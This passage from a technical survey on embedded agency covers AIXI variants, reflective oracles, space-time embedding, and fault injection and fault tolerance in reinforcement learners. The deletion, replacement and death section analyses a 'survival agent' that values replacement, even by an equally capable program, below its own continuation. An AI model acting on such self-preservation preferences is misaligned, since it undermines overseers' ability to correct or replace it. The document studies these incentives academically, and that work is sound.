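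The ignorance reading also has a technical advantage. If the utility function is continuous and non-negative and a program can approximate it from below, then a program can also approximate the worst-case value from below, so each estimate is a guaranteed minimum. Under the death reading, this can fail when some rewards are negative. Leike and Hutter's method for approximating AIXI needs only a weaker property, so it doesn't benefit directly. But the stronger property can help prove that AIXItl, the time-bounded version of AIXI, converges, depending on the strength of the proof system.

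Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory. Treating the missing probability as ignorance does not in itself justify planning for the worst, and they say a well-motivated form of normalisation might be better. They also know of no standard way to redistribute that probability.

Their generalised AIXI lets designers model death by assigning a utility to every finite history as well as every infinite one. Designers can then choose the value of dying, which would otherwise be a side effect of the reward scale. But the utility function must be continuous, or there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent with no discounting gets $1 - 1/t$ for first pressing a button at step $t$, it always gains by waiting one step longer.

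### Deletion, replacement and death

An agent can lose its program for one step, have it replaced by another program, or reach the end of the interaction, and agents value these events differently. For example, the robot might have ten steps left, with a reward of 0.5 per step, when one of these events happens after step 4.

| After step 4 | Reward-seeker | Reward-seeker, with 1 subtracted from each reward | Survival agent |
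|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | −5 | 10 |
| Deletion for one unpaid step, then restoration | 4.5 | −5.5 | 9 |
| Replacement by a program that earns 0.5 | 5 | −5 | 4 |
| Replacement by a program that earns 0 | 2 | −8 | 4 |
| Death | 2 | −2 | 4 |

Only the last row involves missing probability. After a deletion or a replacement, the environment continues to send observations and rewards, so shifting the reward scale by subtraction still changes the value of those outcomes. Replacement by a useless program is as bad as death on the original scale, but much worse after the subtraction. The survival agent values only the running of its own program, so it assigns a lower value even to a replacement that does the job equally well.

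Copying makes the distinction harder to draw, because a program can disappear from one machine and continue on another. Orseau's framework for this case appears in the conference proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider, 2014). Each agent occupies a slot, roughly a robot body or a computer, and the environment can copy the slot's contents elsewhere or delete them. A copy-centred agent gives equal weight to the futures of all its direct copies, while a slot-centred agent counts only what happens in one slot.

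In *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (2014), Orseau gives these agents two choices, and his slides for *The Multi-Slot Framework* (2014) give the results. In the first, an agent receives a reward of $R$ for moving to another slot and $R'$ for staying. A copy-centred agent that knows the environment moves whenever $R > R'$. A slot-centred agent never moves, because it values moving no more than dying.

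In the second deal, the environment makes the copy first and deletes the original a moment later. The copy gets $R$ and the original gets nothing. The copy-centred agent treats each as half of its future. With discount factor $\gamma$, it therefore values always accepting at $R/(2-\gamma)$ and always refusing at $R'/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it accepts only if $R$ is more than 11 times $R'$.

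AIXI accepts the second deal whenever $R$ is larger than $R'$, because it never expects to be the agent that the environment deletes. Any AIXI that can look back on earlier deals has always been the copy that received the reward, so its record contains no deletions. Orseau also considers a slot-centred learning agent whose hypotheses include only environments with this kind of deal. This agent refuses the deal if the environment has never copied it, but if someone has forced it to accept for long enough, it goes on accepting.

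## Agents computed by their own environment

In Ring and Orseau's model of survival, the environment can overwrite an agent's program but can't slow down or crush the outside device that runs it. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring remove this device in two steps. They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment but keep the outside device to run the code, then let the environment do the computing too.

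They start from two earlier definitions of intelligence. Shane Legg's measure scores an agent by the reward it would collect across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. AIXI gets the highest score, since the measure ignores computing time. Under Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, the best agent is the program that performs best on a particular computer. The program runs for a set time per step, perhaps 0.01 seconds, and a default action replaces any answer that comes too late. Russell's definition therefore allows a robot to miss a deadline, but it still treats the robot's computer as outside the warehouse, so a falling barrier can't damage it.

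### Code and memory inside the environment

Orseau and Ring call their first model space embedding. The agent and the environment share a region of memory that holds the agent's code, its record of the past and anything else it stores. At step $t$ the region contains the policy $\pi_t$, which writes a proposal $\pi'_t$ for the region's next contents. The environment reads the proposal and writes the actual contents, $\pi_{t+1}$. The value of a policy is

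$$V(\pi_t, h) = \sum_{\pi'_t} \pi_t(\pi'_t) \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid h')\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(h'\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, h')\bigr], \qquad h' = h\,\pi_t\,\pi'_t,$$

where $h$ lists the earlier policies and proposals, and $\rho$ gives the probability of what the environment writes next. The designers can use a universal prior for $\rho$ or a model of the world that they trust.

Actions and observations no longer need separate symbols. The robot acts by writing "turn left" in the shared region, and the environment moves the robot and writes the camera picture next to its code. If a magnetised plate changes a line of the log or of the program, $\pi_{t+1}$ changes, and the equation computes value from what the changed policy will do. The agent can also predict that engineers will install new code. Orseau and Ring say that AIXI, its time-bounded version and the Gödel machine cannot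 predict this even in principle.

An environment that can read an agent's code can also discriminate against that agent. For every agent $\pi$, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that always gives $\pi$ a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. No agent can therefore be asymptotically as good as every other agent in all environments. In the warehouse, a manager might copy the robot's program on the first morning and withhold its reward forever if the program matches one on his desk. A program with one extra blank line would drive identically and earn the full reward. Adding the blank line later would not help, because the manager kept a copy of the original. An environment that receives only the robot's actions can penalize how it drives, but can't distinguish between two programs that drive identically.

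This result means that no agent is best in every environment, but one agent can still have the best average. An environment that singles out $\pi$ has to contain a description of $\pi$, so a universal prior gives it little weight when $\pi$ is complicated. If $\pi$ takes 1,000 bits to describe, the weight is at most about $2^{-1000}$, up to a constant factor, and the environment has almost no effect on the average.

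### When the environment does the computing

In the second model, space-time embedding, the environment runs the agent's program with whatever memory and computing power it has. Orseau and Ring replace the factor $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$, which stood for the outside device's work, with a probability that the environment itself produces the proposal. They then merge writing the proposal and replacing it into a single step. Their final definition is

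$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

- $\pi_1$ is the agent's initial state, including its program, and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of initial states at most $\tilde l$ bits long.
- $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of states the agent has been in before step $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ also includes step $t$.
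- $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the environment puts the agent in state $\pi_t$ next. It covers the agent's own calculations, the effects of its actions and any damage.
- $u(\pi_{1:t})$ is the utility of the sequence so far, between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$.
- $V(\pi_{1:t})$ is the value of everything that comes later.

This equation has a single maximum, over the initial state, whereas AIXI's has one for every future action. The environment's dynamics determine everything after that initial state. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers who write $\pi_1$ make a genuine choice, and add that the programmers are part of the environment too. The length limit $\tilde l$ is necessary because the best initial program might otherwise be infinitely long. It applies only at the start, so the agent can later grow or shrink.

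The definition needs no separate time limit, because the environment keeps changing while the agent computes. Suppose the robot stands at a junction where a forklift may crush it. One program always finds the clear aisle but takes ten seconds, and the chance that the forklift arrives in that time is 0.3. Another takes one second and picks the clear aisle with probability 0.8, and the chance that the forklift arrives in that time is 0.03. If a delivery is worth 1, the slow program is worth 0.7 and the fast one 0.97 × 0.8 = 0.776, so the designers should install the fast one. An agent could also improve its odds by upgrading its own hardware, for instance with a faster processor.

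Calculating the consequences of an action also changes the environment, because the calculation uses power and gives off heat. An agent that predicted everything would have to predict its own predictions. Orseau and Ring avoid having to solve this problem in general because their definition scores each complete program by what would happen if it ran. The winning program deals with self-reference only as far as doing so raises its score.

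### A pattern that has to survive

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. A live cell stays alive if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The agent is a square of cells, perhaps $\sqrt{\tilde l}$ on each side, whose starting pattern the designers choose. The cells around it can start in any state. The agent's utility is 1 while a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", is intact, and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid, can destroy the heart if they hit it.

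The heart might be a 2 × 2 block, which is stable because each of its cells has three live neighbours. Suppose a glider comes from one of four directions with total probability 0.5 and would reach the heart at step 20. Over 100 equally weighted steps, an unprotected heart survives for 60 steps on average. Stationary patterns called eaters can absorb a glider and then repair themselves. A square with room for one eater raises the average to 70 steps, and room for one on each side raises it to 100. With enough space, the best pattern might detect gliders and respond to them, which would be a simple form of learning about its surroundings.

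Unlike the survival agent's utility, the heart does not have to be represented anywhere in the agent. The designers use $u$ to compare starting patterns, and the winning pattern may contain no description of $u$. The equation also has no separate term for death. Once the heart is gone, the cells keep changing and $u$ is 0. The heart may also drift out of the original square intact, so designers who watched only that square would wrongly record a death. Orseau and Ring avoid this mistake by letting $\pi_t$ cover the entire grid after the start, but this leaves no definite boundary between agent and environment.

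*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2017) simplifies the value equation to an expected sum of $\gamma_t\, u(\pi_t)$, where $\pi_t$ is the complete state of a mind and utility depends only on the present state. This version is easier to use, but it can't penalise past damage to a heart unless the present state still shows that damage. Leuenberger's agent also doesn't know its position in the sequence of states, much as a modification-aware agent doesn't know how many steps have passed.

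### Whether the definition assumes too little

Wyeth and Hutter accept that space-time embedding seems to capture all the problems of being part of the world, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. The equation selects the program that does best in the universe as it is, and everything hard about finding that program is inside $\rho$. AIXI can't be run either, but theorists can prove how fast its predictions improve. No comparable result follows from the space-time equation, because an arbitrary $\rho$ need not let any program learn anything.

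Orseau and Ring partly concede this, writing that they greatly lack insight into $\rho$ and that for specialised AI their framework may be a step backwards, since it hides the loop of action and observation. The definition still works as a standard for comparing two given programs in a given world, as with the forklift, but it doesn't help anyone design the programs.

### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

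Other researchers have kept more of AIXI's structure and fixed one fault at a time. Reflective AIXI, which researchers at MIRI introduced in 2015, uses a reflective oracle so that AIXI's hypotheses can include its own behaviour. A program can ask the oracle whether a given program, which may use the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$.

The oracle can answer questions about programs that query it without contradiction, because it may answer at random when the true probability equals $p$. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. A fixed answer of yes or no would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is consistent.

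Reflective AIXI has hypotheses for every environment that a program with this oracle can produce, including environments that contain other reflective AIXIs. Later work found a limit-computable reflective oracle, so an ordinary program with random bits can approximate the agent. Wyeth and Hutter note that this is a better computability result than any shown for AIXI itself.

Reflective AIXI's hypotheses still describe only the environment. It could predict that a magnetised plate will wipe another robot's memory, rewrite its code or stop its processor, because the other robot is part of the environment. It cannot apply the same prediction to itself, because it plans as if its own rule will choose every later action.

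### Self-AIXI and the swimmer

Self-AIXI removes that assumption by predicting its own behaviour. It has a mixture of environments, $\xi$, and a separate mixture of policies, $\zeta$, that it might be running. It chooses

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q_{\xi^\zeta}(h, a),$$

where $Q_{\xi^\zeta}(h,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and then behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. The agent optimises only the present action. As $\zeta$ learns that the agent always makes this kind of improvement, it predicts further improvements, and under some conditions the behaviour approaches AIXI's.

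One condition is that Self-AIXI's own policy be among the policies in $\zeta$. The original paper did not show how to satisfy this condition, but reflective oracles make it possible. Another is that trying an unusual action should not greatly increase the gap between the best achievable value and the value the agent expects from itself. Wyeth (2025) objects in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that this second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, and gives an example in which the condition fails. An agent on an island wants to reach another island and swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

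Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent gives itself only a 0.4 chance of swimming after it jumps, jumping is worth 0.4, so it stays and never learns that it would have swum. AIXI jumps because its equation calculates the value of jumping on the assumption that it will choose the best action once it is in the water.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that the condition fails for the simplicity-weighted priors that universal agents use. It proposes an agent that optimises its next $k$ actions and lets $k$ grow over time. With $k = 2$ the swimmer optimises both the jump and the first stroke, so it jumps. But if the cold water did give it cramp, it would be wrong to assume that it could make that stroke. An agent that trusts its later choices can't allow for losing control of them, but without that trust it may never test whether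 its doubts are right.

### Joint AIXI and the echo

Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter define, uses a single Solomonoff prior $\xi_U$ for the whole sequence of actions and percepts, where a percept is an observation together with a reward. With $h$ for the history so far, its prediction of the next percept is

$$\xi^U(e_t \mid h\,a_t) = \frac{\xi_U(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{\xi_U(h\,a_t)}.$$

Each hypothesis now also predicts the agent's actions, so taking an action changes how probable the hypotheses are. This makes joint AIXI an evidential decision-maker, one that judges an action partly by what the action would reveal.

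Suppose a robot considers it equally likely that its wiring is intact or damaged. If the wiring is intact, the robot turns left with probability 0.9 and gets a reward of 0.8 on the left or 1 on the right. If the wiring is damaged, it turns left with probability 0.1 and gets no reward either way. Turning left would lower the probability of damage to 0.1, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Turning right would raise that probability to 0.9, so it is worth only 0.1, and the robot turns left. If the turn revealed nothing about the wiring, left would be worth 0.4 and right 0.5, so the robot would turn right. Demski and Garrabrant described the same difficulty with their cosmic ray example, but here the agent's hypotheses do include its own damage.

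The environment that joint AIXI can fail to learn is the simplest one Wyeth and Hutter can define, in which the agent picks 0 or 1 and receives the same number back as its reward. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never fully learns this rule. Again and again, without end, the probability it gives to the echoed reward falls below some fixed number less than 1. If that probability were 0.9 on 100 such occasions, the predictor would give all 100 rewards together a probability of only 0.000027. In the limit,

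$$\xi^U(a_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \to 0,$$

where the bars separate the percepts on the left from the actions on the right. AIXI's own prior does not fail in this way. It takes the actions as given, so it always gives the echoed rewards at least the weight of the program "return the action". If that program has a weight of 1/1024, the probability of the whole sequence never falls below 1/1024, whatever the actions.

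Normalising the prior fixes the failure. Wyeth and Hutter show that the probability the normalised predictor assigns to the correct percept approaches 1 in every deterministic environment that AIXI's prior covers, even if an adversary picks the actions. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, but this is an open problem.

The two theorems together also explain the unnormalised predictor's error. The wrong reward gets almost no probability after normalisation, so before normalisation, almost all of the shortfall in the correct reward's probability must be missing probability, assigned to no reward. If a designer interpreted missing probability as the chance of death, a joint AIXI facing this sequence would keep expecting to die in a harmless environment.

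In both theorems, an adversary chooses the actions, whereas a working joint AIXI would choose its own. No program can output the sequence on which it fails, and the agent may never produce that sequence. If it settled on always choosing 1, the best policy here, the history would become a string of ones and the predictor would learn it easily. Nobody has proved that joint AIXI settles on this policy, or that it behaves well in reasonable environments generally.

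### Predicting oneself with an oracle

Wyeth's *Unbounded Embedded Agency* combines these repairs. His agent, self-reflective AIXI, predicts actions and percepts jointly, as joint AIXI does, but uses a reflective oracle so that its own policy is among its hypotheses. Like Self-AIXI, it optimises only its present action. The process that generates its history is one of its hypotheses, so the standard theorem applies and its predictions converge along the path it takes.

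Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits and makes the robot misbehave. Suppose a route through such a room is worth 1 if the robot keeps control and 0 otherwise, and a detour is worth 0.6. AIXI values the route through the room at 1 on every visit, because it always plans to behave properly. If self-reflective AIXI has learned that it keeps control on only 30% of visits, it values the route at 0.3 and takes the detour.

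Self-reflective AIXI does not compensate for every fault. With the lamp that swaps "left" and "right", it still selects left, because it judges an action by what follows when the robot actually performs it. The version of AIXI that recalculates its past actions learns to select right. Self-reflective AIXI can learn that it hits the barrier whenever the lamp is on, so it would avoid switching the lamp on, but it doesn't learn to work around the probe. Wyeth finds this acceptable because he thinks a decision theory should specify which action the agent wants if it has control.

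Wyeth also tried to prove that an agent of this kind is nearly optimal if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing in the same way. He has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof doesn't account for the fact that the agent, like the swimmer, can undervalue actions it doesn't take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a similar agent, mainly to study how several agents can predict one another. The agent's hypotheses are "universes", programs that generate its actions and percepts together. The agent can use a reflective oracle, but the paper also introduces an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. This is a universal predictor whose hypotheses may query the predictor itself, and the paper proves that one exists. A reflective oracle may arbitrarily assign the probability that a program never finishes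 to output 0 or 1, whereas the new predictor leaves that probability out. However, the new predictor requires all agents to share one prior and lets them plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

The paper argues that an agent should expect similar agents to behave similarly, and proves that simplicity-weighted priors always contain such links. Wyeth shows that, with reflective oracles, joint beliefs and Self-AIXI's separate beliefs assign any history the same probability up to a constant factor. The results are compatible because a constant factor can make a large difference at the start but matters less as evidence accumulates.

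Such links could help with the anvil problem, although the paper doesn't apply them to damage. Suppose the robot thinks a magnetised plate has a 50% chance of ruining its controller, and then sees the plate ruin an identical robot's controller. If it also thinks the two controllers are as likely to have independent fates as to be bound to the same fate, its estimate of its own risk rises to 75%. AIXI could not infer this from watching a physical twin. Self-AIXI would find it harder than the robot does, because it uses only its own actions to update the weights of its possible policies.

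### The agent as part of a larger computation

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, also study agents inside worlds like the Game of Life. Unlike Orseau and Ring, they assume that the environment can run any program and that the next state of each part depends only on that part and its immediate surroundings. In the Game of Life, for example, the next state of a 10 × 10 square depends on the square itself and the 44 cells around it, and its state two steps ahead depends on the square and the 96 cells around it.

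The agent is an automaton, a simple machine with an input region, an output region and an internal state. If everything that can affect the internal state over some number of steps comes through the input region, the automaton is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learner with a memory and a partially observable environment. An agent inside its environment fits this standard model only under this condition, which would fail if a glider could reach the internal state from a side that the designers had not counted as input.

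Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that the automaton's finite internal state limits its behaviour, no matter how large that state is. They propose that the automaton should seek "interactivity", meaning future behaviour that is complex on its own but predictable from past experience. An agent that stops learning is suboptimal under a practical version of this goal. In their experiments, networks made only of linear layers sustained interactivity, while networks with nonlinear units did not. The theory is about limited capacity, and its main argument doesn't deal with damage to the agent.

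### Which kinds of damage fit into each framework

An agent that predicts its own actions can represent future damage by its effect on those actions. For example, one hypothesis can predict that after a plate erases the robot's log, the robot will turn as though it had never seen the barrier. Another can predict that the robot will always turn left if the plate installs a new program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explicitly leaves out changes to an agent's policy, whether by the agent or by the environment, but its hypotheses are broad enough to describe the resulting behaviour.

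| Framework | Lost or altered memory | Altered code | Interrupted computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space embedding | Yes | Yes | No, the outside device always finishes |
| Space-time embedding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reflective AIXI | Only in other agents | Only in other agents | Only in other agents |
| Self-AIXI and self-reflective AIXI | Future loss, through later actions | Through later actions | Only as default or faulty actions |
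| Joint AIXI | Future loss, through later actions | Through later actions | As faulty actions or missing probability |
| Embedded universal prediction | Future loss, through later actions | Through later actions | As faulty actions or a universe that stops |
| Automaton in a larger computation | As a change of internal state | Only if the program is in the internal state | No, each update always finishes |

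The agents in the table that keep AIXI's structure all treat their stored history as true. Self-reflective AIXI can foresee that a radioactive room will scramble its log. But once the log is scrambled, the agent updates on the false entries as if they had happened, and may conclude that the room is safe.

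## Memory faults and broken bodies in trained reinforcement learners

Radiation could scramble the log of self-reflective AIXI, but most trained agents keep no complete log. Training compresses their experience into stored numbers that determine their actions. These numbers are therefore both the record of the past and part of the program that uses it. Engineers have damaged them, mostly in simulation, to find out how many errors a trained agent can tolerate. They have also broken the simulated legs, joints and sensors of trained robots.

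### Where a trained agent keeps its memory

The simplest learners use a table with one entry for each state-action pair. Each entry, called a Q-value, estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action in that state and acts well afterwards. A 10 × 10 grid with four possible moves needs 400 entries. After each move, Q-learning shifts one entry part of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the highest entry for the new state.

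When there are too many states to list in a table, the agent uses a neural network instead. The network's memory has three parts. The input buffer holds what the agent currently sees, such as a camera image. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and the activations are the intermediate results between input and action. The processor overwrites the input and activations at every step, but the weights stay the same after training, so an error in a weight can affect every later decision.

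Many network-based learners also have a replay buffer, a store of past experiences on which the program trains repeatedly. Each experience consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The buffer is the closest thing in a trained agent to the history in the theory. But Orseau and Ring's test for counterfeit memory would not work on it, because the actions come from many earlier versions of the policy and some actions were chosen at random.

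### How one flipped bit changes a decision

Small processors often store numbers in a fixed-point format, in which each bit has a fixed value. The format Q(1,4,11) has one bit for the sign, four for the whole-number part and 11 for the fraction. The whole-number bits are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the first fraction bit is worth 1/2. In two's complement, the usual way of writing negative numbers, the sign bit subtracts 16 when it is 1.

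| Bit that flips | Stored pattern | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 0000 10000000000 | 0.5 |
| Last fraction bit | 0 0000 10000000001 | 0.5005 |
| First whole-number bit | 0 1000 10000000000 | 8.5 |
| Sign bit | 1 0000 10000000000 | −15.5 |

Suppose the warehouse robot reaches a fork where turning left is worth 0.5 and turning right is worth 0.75. With a correct table, it turns right. If the first whole-number bit of the left entry flips, the entry becomes 8.5 and the robot turns left. If each left turn then moves the entry a tenth of the way back towards 0.5, the entry falls to 7.7, then to 6.98, and the robot turns left 33 times before it turns right again. In the format Q(1,10,5), which also has 16 bits but uses ten of them for the whole-number part, the same kind of flip adds 512, and the robot turns left 73 times.

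A fault is transient if a stored bit flips once and the machine can later overwrite it with the correct value. Particle strikes and voltage disturbances cause faults of this kind. A permanent fault, usually a manufacturing defect, holds a bit at 0 or at 1 whatever the program writes there. It does no harm as long as the program wants to store that same value. The bit error rate is the share of stored bits that are wrong, so a rate of 1% in a table of 400 eight-bit entries means 32 wrong bits. (Similar faults also occur in the much larger machines that train language models.)

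### Injecting faults into learned navigation

In *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021), Wan, Anwar and colleagues reported what they believed was the first comprehensive study of hardware faults in reinforcement learning. Their smaller task was a grid world with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a trap and 0 otherwise. One learner used a table and the other a neural network, both with eight-bit numbers. The experimenters flipped random bits in a single training episode, or held bits at 0 or 1 throughout training, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. In the larger task, a simulated drone steered by camera and tried to fly as far as possible without a collision.

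In the grid world, transient faults early in training had almost no effect at low error rates. A few runs with flipped bits ended with a higher success rate than runs without any. Wan and colleagues think the errors acted like a small amount of noise, which made the agent explore more. Later faults and higher error rates did much more damage. The network recovered within several episodes, while the table took longer and in some runs had not recovered when training ended.

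Permanent faults did less harm than one might expect, because the agents learned to avoid their effects. If stuck bits corrupted the table's entry for a cell on the usual path, the agent gradually found a path that avoided the cell. It could not distinguish a bad cell from a harmless one whose entry could not hold a good value, but avoiding the cell worked in both cases.

The network was much more sensitive to bits stuck at 1 than to bits stuck at 0. Training failed noticeably at a fault rate of 0.2% when bits were stuck at 1, while bits stuck at 0 had a negligible effect at rates up to 0.7%. The network's weights contained about seven 0s for every 1, so a bit stuck at 1 was much more likely to be wrong. Most weights were also close to zero, and a false 1 in a high-order bit made a small weight very large.

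After training, the harm a fault did depended mostly on its location. In the drone, transient errors in the input image did little harm because they lasted for one frame and neighbouring pixels carry similar information. Errors in the activations were worse, and errors in the weights were worse still, since the network uses each weight many times. Permanent faults in the activations made the task impossible. The first two layers discard many errors because they keep only the largest value in each small region and set negative values to zero. The last layer, which selects the drone's action directly, was the most vulnerable. A fault that affected only one decision rarely mattered, because the agent could correct the wrong move afterwards.

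### Why early faults are often repaired

The warehouse robot repaired its inflated left entry because the error made it turn left, and each left turn supplied a correction. An error that makes an entry too low is harder to repair. If the sign bit of the right entry flips, 0.75 becomes −15.25, and the robot stops turning right. It then gets evidence about the right aisle only when it explores by choosing at random.

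It takes 40 right turns to raise the entry above 0.5 again. Early in training, the robot chooses at random on every trip, so it goes right on half of them and the repair takes about 80 trips. If it chooses at random on only one trip in ten, it goes right on 5% of trips and the repair takes about 800. Once it stops exploring, it no longer turns right, so it never repairs the entry.

Training programs normally reduce exploration over time. In the 2021 grid world, Wan and colleagues trained for about 1,000 episodes, and exploration reached its low final level after 100. By episode 900 the policy was nearly finished, so a fault then destroyed much more learning than an early fault did, and the agent had to recover with little exploration and only about 100 episodes left.

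Further training can in principle repair the damage from late transient faults. When training continued after a fault in episode 900, both kinds of agent eventually exceeded a 95% success rate, though the table-based agent needed about twice as many episodes as the network-based one. Once permanent faults passed a certain rate, however, another 1,000 episodes brought no obvious improvement, because the agent no longer explored enough to find a policy that suited the faulty memory.

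This suggests a simple remedy, which is to explore more after a fault. In the scheme that Wan and colleagues tested, a sudden fall in reward of more than 25% within 50 episodes counts as a sign of a transient fault. The exploration rate then rises by

$$\alpha \cdot \min\bigl(f_r,\; f_r \cdot t/T\bigr),$$

where $f_r$ is the fall in reward as a share of the maximum, $t$ is the episode, $T$ is the episode at which exploration normally reaches its final level, and $\alpha$ is 0.8 for the table and 0.4 for the network. If a table-based agent loses half of its maximum reward in episode 900, its exploration rate rises by 40 percentage points. The same loss in episode 50 adds only 20, because the agent is still exploring anyway. If the reward stays below half of the maximum once exploration has settled, the program assumes a permanent fault, returns exploration to its initial level and lowers it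 more slowly.

With this scheme, almost all transient faults before episode 800 became harmless, and later ones did much less damage. The effect of permanent faults fell by only 10%. The scheme needs a trustworthy reward but no trustworthy copy of the memory. It would also respond if the reward fell because the environment had changed.

For trained policies, the same group recorded the range of weights in each layer, added a 10% margin and skipped any calculation with a weight outside that range. This doubled the success rate under faults in the grid world, increased the drone's flight distance by 39% and added less than 3% to the running time. The check can catch a jump from 0.5 to 8.5. It misses a change from 0.5 to 0.4, but such small errors rarely change the choice of action. The check works only if the stored limits remain correct.

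### Several learners and one server

Federated reinforcement learning lets several agents learn a common policy without sharing their data. Each agent trains on its own task and sends its weights to a server, which mixes them and sends back new ones. In *FRL-FI*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2022) injected transient faults into such systems, with 12 agents in grid mazes and four simulated drones.

If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights of agent $i$ and there are $n$ agents, the server returns

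$$\theta_i' = \alpha\,\theta_i + \frac{1-\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\theta_j .$$

As training continues, $\alpha$ approaches $1/n$ and every agent counts equally. With 12 agents, an error of 8 in one agent's weight then changes the average by only 0.67, whereas the same error in a weight sent out by the server reaches the agents at full size. Consistent with this arithmetic, server faults did more damage than agent faults in the experiments, and adding drones made the system more resilient. The group of agents also did better than a single learner, even when the fault was in the server. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the shared policy being trained on wider experience.

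When the drones and server communicated less often, a faulty drone had to wait longer for correct weights from the others, but a faulty server had fewer chances to spread its errors.

To repair faults during training, the server kept a saved copy of its weights and updated it at every fifth exchange. If one agent's reward fell by more than 25% for 50 episodes in a row, that agent received the saved copy. If the rewards of more than half the agents fell this way, the server restored its own weights from the copy. The success rate in the mazes stayed above 96%. Restoring an old state repairs faults here because someone outside the agents decides when to do it, whereas in Orseau and Ring's theory an environment restores an old state to deceive an agent.

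A range check on finished policies, like the one from 2021, raised the success rate under faults 3.3-fold in the mazes and the flight distance 1.4-fold. Together these protections added less than 2.7% to the running time. The usual alternative is to install three copies of the hardware and take a majority vote, but the extra weight and power use seriously burden a small aircraft. In a performance model of one small commercial drone, tripling the hardware cut the safe flight distance by 87.8% compared with the lighter scheme.

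### Training with the errors switched on

A chip uses less energy at a lower voltage, but below a certain level, called $V_{\min}$, some of its memory cells begin to fail. An engineer may deliberately accept these errors to save energy. At a given voltage the same cells fail at every reading, so repeating a calculation does not correct the errors. Standard error-correcting codes may not correct them either, since one stored word can contain several wrong bits.

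Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2023), in *BERRY*, trained drones to fly with such errors. Each training step has four parts:

1. The program calculates how it should change the weights to reduce its prediction error, as in ordinary training.
2. It makes a copy of the weights and flips random bits in the copy at a chosen rate.
3. It calculates how it should change the weights to reduce the error of the damaged copy.
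4. It applies both changes to the undamaged weights.

The resulting weights have to work with and without bit errors. On a simulated delivery task, Wan and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training, using 500 patterns of faulty cells for each case.

| Bit error rate | Success rate with ordinary training | Success rate with BERRY |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| 0.01% | 84.0% | 88.6% |
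| 0.1% | 69.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5% | 48.6% | 79.2% |
| 1% | 33% | 74.8% |

The processor uses only 6.5% of the power of the small drone in the main tests, so most of the energy saved by lowering the processor's voltage is indirect. A cooler processor needs a lighter heatsink, which makes the drone lighter and faster, and shorter flights use less energy. At $0.77\,V_{\min}$, where about 2,200 of the network's 8.8 million weight bits are wrong, each flight used 15.62% less energy than at 1 volt, and the drone completed 18.51% more missions per battery charge. These headline figures include the saving from reducing the voltage to $V_{\min}$, which causes no errors and needs no special training. Compared with flying at $V_{\min}$, flying at $0.77\,V_{\min}$ used 10.95% less energy and allowed 11.99% more missions.

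Lowering the voltage further was counterproductive. At $0.64\,V_{\min}$ about a fifth of the bits were wrong, half of the flights failed, and the drone made such long detours that each flight used 27.5% more energy than at 1 volt.

A drone can also continue learning on the faulty chip, adapting to the particular cells that fail. On a larger drone at $0.70\,V_{\min}$, this raised the success rate from 63.8% to 84.8%. The learning used about 2,700 joules, while the improved policy saved about 10 joules per flight compared with the best policy trained in advance. The drone would therefore need about 260 flights to save as much energy as the learning used.

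Wan and colleagues simulated the flights, but they also tested error patterns measured on two real chips, and the policy still succeeded on 77% to 86% of flights. BERRY injects errors into the weights and activations but not the replay buffer, so the drone learned from an accurate record of its experience even when its policy contained errors.

### A policy spread over ten thousand signs

BERRY and MulBERRY, its 2024 extension to several robots, still store the policy in an ordinary neural network, where a few bits can have a large effect. In *Vector Symbolic Policy Gradient* (2026), Masukawa, Yun and colleagues spread each action's memory over thousands of numbers, so no single bit has much influence.

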